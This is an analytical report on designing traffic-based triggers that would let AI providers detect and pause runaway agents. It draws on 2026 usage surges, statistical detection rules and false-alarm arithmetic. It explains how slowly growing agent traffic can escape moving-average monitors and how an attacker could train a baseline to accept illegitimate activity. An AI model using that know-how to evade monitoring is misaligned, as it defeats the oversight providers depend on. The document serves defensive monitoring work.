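The rest probably had several causes. Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026) cites a general shift from chatbots to agents, which it says drives about seven times as much computing. Cheap Chinese models made that shift affordable. Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that one of them, MiniMax M2.5, reached 2.45 trillion tokens in a week in the second half of February, a rise of nearly 200%. These explanations overlap, since an OpenClaw user who picks a MiniMax model adds to both counts. The first week of January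 also includes a holiday, so the starting figure may have been unusually low.

The traffic did not fall back afterwards. Sacra puts OpenRouter at more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May, or at least 21 trillion a week, which means growth had slowed to about 4% a week. Sacra's February figure of 1 trillion a day is only a little over half of what 13 trillion a week implies. It fits early January better, and shows how much two published figures for one company can differ when traffic changes this fast.

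This would have affected a large provider much less. OpenClaw's 1.7 trillion tokens a week on the router would have been under 2% of Google's API traffic in February. Providers still noticed OpenClaw because many owners connected it to them directly. In April, Anthropic stopped letting people run it on a flat monthly Claude subscription, saying that such tools put too much strain on its systems.

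Ordinary growth is also far sharper when each agent program is counted separately, which complicates the case for doing so. OpenClaw's count, for example, would have looked like an emergency for most of February. MiniMax's tripling in a week suggests that separate counts by model have the same problem.

### Anthropic's forecast

A provider's own growth forecast can also be an unreliable baseline, even though the provider knows its customers and plans. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year but had seen annualised growth of about 80-fold in the first quarter.

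"Annualised" means that the business would multiply by 80 in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. In the quarter itself it grew about threefold (the fourth root of 80), while the plan implied 1.8-fold growth, so by the end of March Anthropic was at about 1.7 times its forecast. If traffic grew in step with the business and at a steady pace, it would have passed the forecast by 10% after 17 days and by 50% after 71. Business growth alone would then have tripped a trigger set 50% above the forecast in mid-March.

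The error is much smaller for a baseline that the provider updates every week. These are the average weekly rates for the periods of growth described so far, along with Codex, whose usage OpenAI said in March was growing by more than 70% a month:

| Traffic | Period | Growth over the period | Average growth a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's API | October 2025 to October 2026 | 4.6-fold | 3% |
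| OpenAI's API | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.5-fold | 4% |
| OpenRouter | Year to April 2026 | 11.1-fold | 5% |
| Anthropic, if traffic matched its growth | First quarter of 2026 | 3-fold | 9% |
| Codex | One month in early 2026 | 1.7-fold | 13% |
| OpenRouter | Early January to 9 February 2026 | 2-fold | 15% |

The 11.1-fold figure comes from Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an analysis of the router's weekly data.

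Using last week's traffic as this week's baseline would normally put the baseline 3 to 5% too low for a large provider, and 15% too low during the fastest growth recorded here. Steep growth is a manageable problem for a trigger. The main difficulty is jumps within hours or days, which weekly averages hide.

### Five surges

None of these surges involved an emergency of the kind a trigger is meant to catch:

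| Date | Cause | Size | Speed of rise | Duration | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | ChatGPT's new image generator goes viral | Over 700 million images in about nine days | A million new users in one hour at its height | More than a week | OpenAI set temporary rate limits and delayed the release to free users |
| November 2025 | Google launches Gemini 3 Pro | Three times the daily tokens of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's fastest adoption of any model | Still at that level in February | Google tightened limits for free users |
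| January and February 2026 | OpenClaw and other agents spread | OpenRouter's weekly tokens double | Five weeks | Traffic never fell back | Anthropic later ended the use of OpenClaw on flat subscriptions |
| February and March 2026 | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Record daily sign-ups for Claude | Days | At least a week of records | Anthropic had to repair an outage on 2 March |
| March 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 | About 5 trillion tokens a day | Within a week | Record use in agent work at the end of the month | OpenAI added smaller, faster versions |

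The image generator caused the fastest of these surges. OpenAI released it on 25 March, and within two days Altman wrote that the company's chips were "melting". ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour on 31 March, but that was only about 0.2% of the 500 million people who then used it each week. The strain came from making pictures, which takes much more computing than a short written reply, so a count of text tokens might have missed most of the load.

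The GPT-5.4 figure comes from *GPT-5.4 API ramps explosively* by AI Launch Radar, which collects news from other outlets. Five trillion tokens a day is nearly a quarter of what OpenAI's whole API was handling at the end of March. Total traffic may not have grown by that much, though, because many customers presumably switched from an older OpenAI model. Gemini 3 Pro's daily tokens also partly replaced those of its predecessor. A new model's own traffic starts at zero, so a percentage threshold on that traffic makes no sense in the first days after launch.

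A political dispute, rather than a product launch, set off the rush to Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it. By the next day Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Anthropic reported record sign-ups every day that week and more than 60% more free users than in January, but app rankings and sign-ups don't show how many tokens the new users used. A free user of a chat app typically uses far fewer than a busy coding agent.

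### Surges a provider can schedule

The provider schedules launches, price changes and changes to usage limits, so whoever runs the trigger can know the date and even the hour in advance. They can then raise the threshold or have more staff on duty.

A price cut can cause a normal surge in traffic. In July 2026 OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest version, by roughly 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Customers who kept their spending the same could buy five times as many tokens. If Luna had carried a tenth of OpenAI's traffic and all its customers had done this, total traffic would have risen by 40%. OpenAI had been weighing price cuts for weeks, so it had plenty of time to prepare, but it could not know how customers would respond. Some would keep the savings, and others would move work to Luna from more expensive models, which adds nothing to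 total traffic.

Changes to usage limits can be more abrupt. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both adjusted their limits as well as their prices. If a provider resets everyone's allowance at the same moment, perhaps to make up for an outage, customers who had run out can all start again at once. If a tenth of demand had been waiting for the reset, traffic would rise by about 11% within minutes because of a change listed in the provider's own release notes.

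Served traffic can also jump when a provider that has been turning requests away adds computing capacity, such as a new data centre, and can meet more of the existing demand. A provider that tracks refused requests would see refusals fall as served traffic rose. When demand surges against a fixed capacity, refusals tend to rise instead.

A launch date can be known in advance without knowing how large the surge will be, and past launches are a poor guide. After releasing GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, OpenAI said that its API revenue was growing more than twice as fast as after any earlier release and that Codex revenue had doubled in under seven days, according to Newsquawk's *Open AI says after launch of GPT-5.5, it is the strongest model*. Revenue can rise faster than traffic if the new model costs more per token. Even so, a trigger set to allow for the largest previous launch could easily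 have tripped during the GPT-5.5 launch.

### Surges nobody schedules

A provider can't know in advance when viral use, news or a rival's failure will cause a surge. An independent developer created OpenClaw, and the companies whose models it used could not control when it would become popular. Anthropic knew about its dispute with the Pentagon, but could hardly have planned for people to install Claude in support. When one provider fails, its customers may move to another within minutes, especially if they use a router that switches automatically.

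The image generator belongs partly in both groups. OpenAI chose the launch date but not the trend that followed, in which people turned family photographs into cartoons in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli. A trigger relaxed for only the first two or three days after the launch would have been back at its normal setting when the million users arrived.

Size does not distinguish scheduled surges from unscheduled ones. Speed is a slightly better guide, because a provider can introduce a model or a price cut to a few customers first and slow the rollout if its servers are overloaded, but it can't control how quickly a news story brings in traffic. Unscheduled surges are therefore the harder test for any threshold.

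### What the public figures leave out

Providers report their traffic in tokens per minute, but none in these examples has published a minute-by-minute series. Each figure is a single number, and the company rarely says whether it is an average or a peak. In the earlier example of a daily cycle, the busiest hour is 25% above the average, so the gap between peak and average could be larger than a month's growth. Companies also choose when to publish. OpenAI's 15 billion figure appeared in an announcement to investors, and Google's figures mostly come from earnings calls, where companies want to show strong growth.

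Weekly data can hide short surges. If traffic tripled for one hour and then returned to normal, the week's total would rise by only about 1.2%. OpenRouter could have had dozens of such hours in early 2026 that don't show in its weekly counts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often a trigger that checks traffic every minute would have tripped, and only the providers have the records to test one properly.

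Tool calls are a partial exception, because OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* include a chart of tool use across models, as well as weekly tokens and request lengths. But OpenRouter was carrying 13 trillion tokens a week, less than a tenth of what OpenAI's API alone was handling by the end of March. The large providers' published totals can't simply be added together to fill the gap, because they don't all cover the same products.

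There is almost no published data on agent sessions or on how many new agents each existing agent starts. That ratio is one of the most promising signals for triggering an automatic pause, but some popular coding tools routinely split a job among many helper agents, and a product update could raise the ratio overnight. Nobody outside the providers can tell whether it is 0.2 or 0.9 on a normal day, or how much it changes when a new agent goes viral.

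## Setting the threshold

Four rules could set the threshold, and they differ mainly in what they treat as normal.

### A fixed ceiling

The simplest rule trips whenever traffic passes a set number of tokens. It is easy to explain and audit, and it still trips if an emergency builds slowly. But normal business growth eventually trips it too. A ceiling of 12.8 trillion tokens a week, twice OpenRouter's level in early January 2026, would have tripped in the week ending 9 February. Doubling the ceiling after each trip would have led to four more false trips by the last full week of November, when OpenRouter handled 250 trillion tokens.

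Just after each doubling, the ceiling would also have been too high to help. To reach it, an emergency would have had to produce about as much traffic as all the router's customers combined.

A fixed ceiling works better for measures that don't grow with the business, such as the number of steps in a single session or the number of new agents per existing agent. The second measure becomes dangerous at 1, whatever the provider's size.

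### A multiple of the recent average

A provider can avoid constant resetting by comparing traffic with its own recent average. In a common version, the average m updates with every reading x:

m(t) = b × m(t−1) + (1 − b) × x(t)

The rule trips when x(t) is at least (1 + a) × m(t−1), where a is the permitted excess over the average, m. A number b, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average adapts.

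Siris and Papagalou (2004), in *Application of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks*, tried this rule on attacks that swamp a server with half-finished connections. They added artificial attacks to two days of real network traffic, set a = 0.5 and b = 0.98, and took a reading every ten seconds. The rule raised an alarm after four readings in a row above the limit. It caught every attack. It raised no false alarms when the attacks added about 250% to normal traffic, but 32% of its alarms were false when they added only 50%.

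The rule's limit, set 50% above the previous week's traffic, is far above OpenRouter's growth. Traffic rose by about 15% a week in early 2026 and 17% a week in mid-November. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that October's total was 37% higher than September's, which works out to only about 7% a week.

But an average that adjusts to legitimate growth will also adjust to growth caused by an emergency. If traffic grows by a fraction g at every reading, the ratio of traffic to its average settles at 1 + g/(1 − b), so the rule never trips while g stays below a × (1 − b). With the settings above and one reading an hour, that limit is 1% an hour, and traffic could grow fivefold in a week without a trip. Slowing the average to b = 0.998 lowers the limit to 0.1% an hour, or 18% a week. OpenRouter's November growth would have been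 only just within that limit, and the rule would still miss any emergency that kept total growth below it.

An attacker could exploit this. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), lists it among the known weaknesses of software that learns what is normal on a computer system, because an attacker can gradually train the software to treat illegitimate activity as normal. A provider can stop the average from updating while traffic is suspiciously high, but then a lasting and harmless change, like the arrival of OpenClaw, keeps the trigger tripped until someone resets it. A sensible backstop is a fixed ceiling well above current traffic that only a person can raise, perhaps once a month after checking where the growth came from.

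### A deviation from a seasonal forecast

A recent average also lags behind the rise in activity every weekday morning, because it doesn't account for the time of day as a seasonal forecast does. The widely used Holt-Winters method makes such a forecast by adding together a current level, a trend and a correction for the hour or the day of the week, and it updates all three as new readings arrive. The trigger then depends only on the forecast's error.

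The deviation z is the forecast error measured in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical size of the forecast's misses. If the forecast is 100 units, the standard deviation is 5 and actual traffic is 110, z is 2. The examples below assume that a standard deviation is 5% of traffic, which is a guess because there is no public minute-by-minute data.

If forecast errors are normally distributed, a limit of 3 standard deviations causes a false trip on about 1 reading in 740, or about 710 a year with one reading a minute. A limit of 4.3 reduces the rate to about 1 in 100,000, and a limit of 5.2 to about 1 in 10 million. If one standard deviation is 5% of forecast traffic, the 5.2 limit would trip when traffic was 26% above forecast.

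The launch of GPT-5.4 shows how hard it is to tell whether a past surge would have tripped this rule. If the model's 5 trillion tokens a day were all new traffic, OpenAI's total rose by 30%, or 6 standard deviations, which is enough to trip the rule if the forecast had not yet adjusted. If half of those tokens had moved from older models, the total rose by 13%, well below the limit.

Simple forecasts sometimes work at least as well as more elaborate ones. Münz and Carle (2008), in *Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, compared several combinations of forecasts and control charts on seven weeks of traffic from a regional internet company. A simple moving forecast with a limit on single readings gave good results under various conditions. They also found that the size of the forecast errors still depended on the time of day, so a provider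 should probably estimate a separate standard deviation for each hour. If that estimate updates automatically, an emergency that makes traffic more erratic will widen the limits meant to catch it.

### A cumulative sum

A limit on single readings throws away the evidence of a small rise that lasts. A cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps it:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

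The sum S starts at zero, and the trigger trips when S exceeds h. Subtracting the allowance k from every reading pulls the sum back towards zero when activity is normal, and the floor at zero stops low readings overnight from offsetting high ones in the morning. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a steady rise of 2 standard deviations adds 1.5 at each reading, so the sum goes 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 and the trigger trips at the fourth reading. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 4.01 readings with realistic noise.

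These popular settings are far too sensitive for a pause. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives a formula for the average number of readings between false trips:

(e^c − c − 1) / (2k²), where c = 2k(h + 1.166)

With k = 0.5 and one reading a minute, it gives these results:

| Threshold h | Average time between false trips | False trips a year | Minutes to catch a rise of 1 standard deviation | Minutes to catch a rise of 2 |
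|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours | 560 | 11 | 4 |
| 9.7 | 10 weeks | 5 | 20 | 7 |
| 14.3 | 20 years | 0.05 | 29 | 10 |

Raising h increases the time between false trips exponentially but the detection delay only linearly. Going from a false trip every 16 hours to one every 20 years adds six minutes to the time needed to detect a rise of 2 standard deviations. A single-reading limit would have to be set at 5.2 standard deviations to make false trips as rare. It would take about a day on average to catch the same rise, because it would trip only when random noise pushed a reading far enough above the raised level. For a jump of 6 standard deviations, the single-reading limit is slightly faster. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both.

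The cumulative sum also did better in Siris and Papagalou's experiment. On small attacks, less than 9% of its alarms were false, compared with 32% for the multiple of the average. It took about ten readings to react to small attacks and under three to react to large ones. Developers already use cumulative sums on AI systems. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), for example, applies them to signs that a single agent is going wrong.

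However, a cumulative sum also adds up the forecast's errors. If a provider uses the same minute last week as its baseline and traffic grows by 5% a week, every reading is 1 standard deviation too high, and even the strictest threshold in the table trips within half an hour. With growth of 3% a week, it trips in about two and a half hours. The forecast therefore has to include the growth trend, and with k = 0.5 it can't stay more than 2.5% too low for long without tripping the threshold.

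Even so, a cumulative sum on the errors of a seasonal forecast looks like the best of the four rules for a large provider, with a single-reading limit for sudden jumps and a fixed ceiling for slow rises. When it trips, investigators can also start from the last time the sum was at zero, since the rise probably began just after that.

### How many trips would be real

Even a rule that is rarely wrong on any one check can produce mostly false trips, because it runs so often. A provider that checks every minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If the rule trips wrongly on 1 check in 100,000, that is about 5.26 false trips a year. Suppose emergencies big enough to show in traffic happen once every ten years, and the rule detects half of them. That gives 0.05 real trips a year, so 0.05 / (0.05 + 5.26), or about 0.9%, of all trips are real.

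The emergency rate and the chance of catching one are assumptions, and nobody has the records to replace them with measurements. Changing one figure at a time shows which ones matter:

| Assumption changed | Share of trips that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| The trigger catches every emergency | 1.9% |
| An emergency comes every year | 8.7% |
| The provider checks once an hour | 36% |
| The rule errs on 1 check in 10 million | 49% |

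Lowering the error rate helps far more than perfecting detection, which makes little difference. Checking hourly also works well, but it could add most of an hour to the delay before a pause.

Axelsson made the same argument about software that detects break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event it is meant to detect is. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

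Axelsson imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms would be real if the software caught every break-in, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. At the same rate, under 1% of the traffic trigger's alarms would be real, because emergencies are about a hundred times rarer per check than Axelsson's break-ins are per event. Every detector in Axelsson's review that worked by learning normal behaviour raised false alarms at no less than ten times that rate.

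### Why the simple sum is too hopeful

The calculation treats every minute as an independent draw with the same odds, but in real traffic a busy minute tends to follow another busy minute. In an example from Bourazas, a cumulative sum designed to trip falsely every 200 readings did so every 38 when each reading's deviation carried over half of the previous one. The usual remedy is to build the carry-over into the forecast, so that only the unpredictable part of each reading is added to the sum.

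Requests to AI models also come in bursts, and how bursty they are changes over time. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service. Requests for one large model were bursty on Monday and Tuesday but steadier by Thursday. For a smaller model, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90% of the requests, so a few companies' schedules could change the total traffic.

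Such changes can ruin a carefully chosen threshold. Suppose a provider estimates its standard deviation in a calm week and the true value then doubles. A limit set at 5.2 standard deviations is now only 2.6 true standard deviations, and false trips rise from one every 19 years to about seven a day. The strictest cumulative sum in the earlier table would trip falsely about every eight hours.

False trips also come in clusters. Five in a year might all happen on one unusual afternoon, which is much less disruptive than five separate incidents. But a rule that seems to work very well for months can trip falsely several times on the day of a big launch.

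Harmless surges in demand are a bigger problem than random variation. A news story or a viral product moves traffic far more, and calculations based on a bell curve don't allow for that. If one harmless surge a year tripped the rule, less than 5% of trips would be real, even if random variation never caused a false one. Providers had several large surges in the year to March 2026, so a threshold alone almost certainly can't ensure that half of all trips are real.

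A provider couldn't prove that its rule met the 1-in-10-million standard either. Ten million minutes is 19 years. To be 95% confident that the error rate was that low, the provider would need about 57 years of traffic without a false trip, and its business would change completely in that time.

### How late the trip would come

Suppose runaway agents start at 0.01% of a provider's traffic and their number doubles every hour. The time until they reach a given share is the number of doublings needed, so they add 20% after log₂(20 / 0.01), or about 11 hours. For a provider with as much traffic as Google's API, it looks like this:

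| Traffic added | Hours since the start | Busy agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 5 |
| 5% | 9.0 | 2,700 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 5,300 |
| 20% | 11.0 | 10,600 |
| 50% | 12.3 | 26,500 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 50% delays the trip by only an hour and 20 minutes. That is a good reason to set it high if the aim is to avoid false trips, though the emergency is two and a half times as large by then. Either way, the agents have had most of a working day and a night to do damage, whereas the cloud takeover that Anthropic described took about three hours.

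A cumulative sum would do somewhat better. With h = 14.3 and a good forecast, it would trip after about nine hours, when the agents were adding about 5%.

Narrowing the count to a single agent program would save much more time. If all the runaway agents used a program that normally accounts for 2% of the provider's traffic, they would add 20% to that program's count after only 5.3 hours, when there were about 210 of them. But each separate count adds another chance for error, so a provider that watched 100 programs, each with an error rate of 1 in 10 million a minute, would be back to five false trips a year.

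The speed of doubling matters most. If the agents doubled every ten minutes, they would add 20% to traffic in under two hours and bring the increase to 50% about 13 minutes later. If they doubled every week, they would need 11 weeks to add 20%, and even in the eleventh week they would raise total traffic by only 9%. OpenRouter's ordinary growth was faster than 9% a week for much of 2026, so a trigger with a moving baseline would very likely treat the agents' traffic as normal growth.

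### Weighing a false pause against a missed emergency

Whether to act on a trip depends on how likely it is to be real and how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the chance that a trip is real, B the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the harm that acting would do if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, that is, when B/C is greater than (1 − p)/p. If 0.9% of trips are real, B has to be more than about 110 times C, but if half are real, B only has to exceed C.

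An alert can easily reach a ratio of 105. If each alert takes $2,000 of staff time to investigate, alerts pay for themselves when a real one prevents more than $210,000 of harm. A pause that cost customers $20 million would have to prevent more than $2.1 billion. Both costs are invented for illustration. B counts only the harm that can still be prevented when the trigger trips, which may be a small part of the total after nine or eleven hours.

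Whether the risk of a catastrophe justifies frequent false pauses depends on how much harm it would do, how often it would happen and how much of the harm a pause would prevent, and nobody knows these inputs to within a factor of ten. If only 0.9% of trips were real but each real one prevented $1 trillion of harm, the average benefit would be over $9 billion per trip. But catastrophes on that scale are presumably much rarer than one visible emergency in ten years. If they came once in a thousand years, the average benefit would fall to about $95 million per trip. If the pause also came too late to prevent more than a tenth of the harm, the average would be $9.5 million, less than the assumed cost of the pause.

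False pauses also reduce the benefit of later pauses, an effect the simple formula leaves out. After a few false pauses, customers will arrange to switch automatically to another provider or to an open-weight model, so the next pause will stop less of the dangerous traffic. Managers will also be under pressure to raise the threshold or turn the trigger off.

False alerts do less damage, but too many can lead staff to ignore the alarm. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, and argues that they may ignore it even when they have time to investigate every warning. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Five alerts a year seems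 manageable, particularly since many would lead staff to an outage or a runaway customer program worth fixing anyway, but staff would soon stop investigating if there were 560 a year.

A provider could respond to an alarm with something milder than a full pause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists human review and the suspension of a single feature among the possible responses. If the provider set two thresholds on the same sum, with an alert at 9.7 and a pause at 14.3, the pause would follow the alert by three minutes for a steady rise of 2 standard deviations, and by about ten minutes for the agents that double every hour. Few people could diagnose a surge in that time, and a large harmless surge would pass both thresholds anyway. An automatic pause therefore needs some evidence besides a higher reading of the same count.

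## Telling an emergency from a crowd

Other evidence can come from which accounts are sending the extra traffic, how regularly they send it, and whether their requests are working. Website operators have looked for similar evidence since around 2000. A site can go down because a news story sends it a crowd of visitors, or because someone floods it with junk requests, which is called a denial-of-service attack. The two can look the same on a graph of requests per minute.

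### Crowds and attacks on websites

In *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002) compared server logs from surges of legitimate visitors with logs from attacks. One crowd visited a site where viewers could play along with a television show, and the other visited a site with live results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. Of the play-along site's 13 million requests that day, 71% arrived within 100 minutes. The attack logs came from two sites where someone was guessing passwords and five that Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in 2001, had tried to infect.

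The crowds had more visitors than usual, each sending slightly fewer requests as the server slowed down. A password guesser typically sent 600 to 1,000 requests a minute from a single address, while each machine infected with Code Red sent a steady three or six a minute. Attackers also repeatedly requested the same one to three files, while a crowd's requests covered thousands of pages.

The clearest difference was how many of the visitors' networks had been used to visit the site before. Jung and colleagues grouped neighbouring internet addresses into clusters, each roughly one organisation's network. Of the clusters active during the two crowds, 42.7% and 82.9% had visited earlier, compared with at most about 14% in the Code Red logs. The grouping was necessary because few individual addresses had visited before, even in the crowds. The researchers proposed that an overloaded server choose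 which requests to drop based on each visitor's request rate and whether their cluster had visited before. They acknowledged that this would be unfair to people on small networks, which are less likely to have earlier visits on record.

Two crowds are weak evidence. Wendell and Freedman, who later studied thousands of crowds in *Going Viral*, noted that earlier work had only a few anecdotal examples. By 2005, attackers had also adapted by renting thousands of hijacked computers that browsed like ordinary visitors. Kandula, Katabi and colleagues wrote in *Botz-4-Sale* (2005) that these machines' requests differed from real ones "in intent but not in content". The researchers' defence showed each new visitor a picture puzzle when the server was overloaded. People solved the puzzle or gave up, but the hijacked machines kept sending requests, so the server blocked any address with 32 unanswered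 puzzles.

In *Parametric Differences*, Bhatia, Mohay and colleagues (2011) found a sharp contrast between a 2007 attack and the crowds of web visitors during the 1998 football World Cup. Each attacking address sent about 870 packets a minute, while each football fan's address sent about three requests. But the attack was a crude flood that looked nothing like web browsing, and Bhatia and colleagues expected attackers to soon start imitating the irregular timing of real visitors.

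Kung, Lee and colleagues (2015) judged in *A Practical System for Guaranteed Access in the Presence of DDoS Attacks* that telling crowds from attacks was no longer enough protection. They proposed giving every visitor a timestamped ticket that guaranteed a turn within a limited time. *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026) still describes the two as hard to distinguish.

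### Why agents weaken these tests

The website tests mostly rely on the assumption that legitimate visitors are people. But bots now make about 57% of web requests, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare reported in The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that website owners should care about what a visitor is doing and whether the site can support it, since owners may welcome some bots and want to keep some people out.

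Several of the old warning signs are now ordinary behaviour on AI services. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied 11.7 million requests from two weeks on a large agent platform. Automatic triggers started 36% of the tasks, at a fairly even rate around the clock. 88% of recurring tasks belonged to jobs that typically ran at least every half-hour. When an agent worked alone on a task, the median time between its requests was about eight seconds. Total requests still fell on weekday nights, to 18% of the daytime level, but one account working steadily at 3 a.m. is very weak evidence of an emergency.

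Heavy traffic from a small share of sessions is also normal. The busiest 5% of sessions sent 56% of the requests on that platform, and most of those requests came from sessions in which people had started every task.

Agents can even reverse one of the website tests. The crowds that Jung and colleagues studied slowed down when the server did, but Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *SMetric* that an agent may treat a slow reply as a failed request. Its software may then try again, so a harmless crowd of agents could send more requests as the servers slow down. A rule like the one in *Botz-4-Sale*, which blocks whoever keeps sending requests after a refusal, would shut out many paying customers.

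### Seven quick checks

The provider can still learn a lot in a few minutes by combining several weak signs. The checks that are fastest and need the least content come first. The times are rough estimates for searches that engineers have prepared in advance.

| Check | What the provider reads | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Launch calendar | Its own plans, the news, rivals' status pages | Under a minute |
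| Repeated failures | Error codes, fingerprints of tool calls | 1–2 minutes |
| Concentration | Traffic per account and per agent program | 1–2 minutes |
| New accounts | Sign-up dates | 1–2 minutes |
| Timing | The time of each request | 10 minutes or more |
| Mix of tools | The names of the tools called | 10 minutes |
| New agents | The length and opening text of conversations | 10 minutes or more |

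The **launch calendar** should include updates to popular agent programs as well as launches, price changes and limit resets. An entry explains a surge only if it fits both the affected product and the size of the rise. Even a matching entry doesn't show that the surge is harmless, because a scheduled update can be faulty.

Repeated failures are of two kinds. The provider may have refused a request, which its error codes show, but refusals and retries rise in any overload. Or the model may have answered normally while the tool it called keeps failing on the customer's machine. The provider's error codes don't show this second kind, so the better sign is the same tool call appearing repeatedly in one session. The provider can detect repeats without anyone reading the text by converting each call into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and comparing the hashes. It has to compare them only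 within a session, because *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that repeated tool requests across different sessions are common in normal use.

The provider should subtract each account's usual traffic from its current traffic to see which accounts caused the rise. If one customer caused half of it, a phone call may explain it. If thousands of accounts share it, the provider should then break the rise down by agent program, model and region.

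The share of new accounts in a surge is easy to measure but can easily mislead. A viral product brings in many new accounts, but so does a network of fraudulent ones. A faulty program or a set of stolen keys brings in almost none, so the website rule that familiar visitors are probably harmless would let either one through.

A simple measure of how regular an account's timing is is the standard deviation of the gaps between its requests, divided by the average gap. It is near 0 for a program on a fixed timer and about 1 for requests that arrive at random. Many legitimate jobs run on timers, so regularity within one account is weak evidence of an emergency. Supposedly unrelated accounts that start, stop and change speed together are more suspicious. A missing night-time dip in traffic takes hours to show, so it is nearly useless in the first minutes of a surge.

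**Mix of tools.** *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding-agent sessions on the software site GitHub, shows what is normal for one kind of agent. Of its 28.5 million tool calls, 39.9% worked with files, 37.4% ran commands in a shell (a text window for controlling a computer) and 14.2% dealt with setup and progress. Starting helper agents was one of several activities that together made up 2.6%. If it rose to 10% on its own, the agents' behaviour would have changed, though the cause might only be a new feature. Other kinds of agent need their own baselines. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's API, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

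**New agents.** This check is the hardest because Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. While trying to spread work across servers, Wang and colleagues found that the number of earlier messages in a request shows whether it is the first in a session. Counting these first requests gives the number of new sessions without storing anyone's history. The count doesn't show whether a person or another agent started a session, but a jump in new sessions per active account is a useful proxy, because a viral launch adds both accounts and sessions, while agents that start more agents under the same key add only sessions.

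### Two surges of the same size

Suppose a provider with as much traffic as Google's API sees a 20% rise within an hour, or about 75,000 extra requests a minute from 10,600 busy agents. In one version of the story, an independent developer has released an agent app that goes viral. It has 53,000 users, and a fifth of their agents are working at any moment. In the other version, an update to a popular coding agent has left 10,600 copies retrying a command that always fails. These figures are invented, but they show how the checks work together:

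| Check | Viral app | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Launch calendar | Nothing listed | Update released an hour ago |
| Extra requests that repeat a failed step | 4% | 85% |
| Accounts behind the rise | 53,000, none dominant | 3,000, none dominant |
| Share of the rise from accounts under a week old | 70% | 1% |
| Gaps between requests | Uneven | Nearly identical |
| Tools | Web pages, email, calendars | One shell command |
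| New sessions per active account | Normal | Below normal |

Checking the calendar is misleading here, because it suggests an innocent explanation for the fault but none for the harmless app. The number of accounts doesn't help much either, but breaking down each surge by program would show that a single program caused nearly all of it in both cases.

The repeated failures distinguish the two surges within a couple of minutes. The sign-up dates then fit newcomers in one case and existing customers in the other. The slower checks give the same result, and the low count of new sessions suggests that the stuck agents are not multiplying. The provider should let the viral app run and find more capacity if it can. It should contact the coding agent's maker and restrict the agent. Someone has to look at the command the agent is repeating to judge how urgent this is. An agent that keeps failing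 to open a file is wasting money, but one that keeps sending payments because it never receives a confirmation is doing real damage.

The value of a check depends on how much more often its result appears in emergencies than in harmless surges. Suppose 5% of trips are real emergencies, or odds of 1 to 19. If a high share of repeated failures is 20 times as common in emergencies as in harmless surges, seeing it raises the odds to 20 to 19, or a 51% chance of an emergency. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance to 95%.

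But the signs in the faulty update are far from independent. An agent stuck in a loop repeats its failures, calls one tool and acts at regular intervals, so those three results are largely the same evidence. Nobody has published the ratios for AI traffic. A provider could start to estimate them by running the checks on its past surges and outages.

### What gave misuse away

Deliberate misuse is harder to recognise than a fault. A hacking campaign using stolen API keys would come from established accounts, most of its requests would work, and its shell commands might resemble a software company's, so all seven checks could come back normal.

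In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the prompts used to covertly copy its models differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, a request many honest customers might make. The pattern became clear only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Volume was only part of the evidence, and some resellers obscured it by mixing the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A provider can look for similar prompts automatically, but that requires much more access to content than counting requests does.

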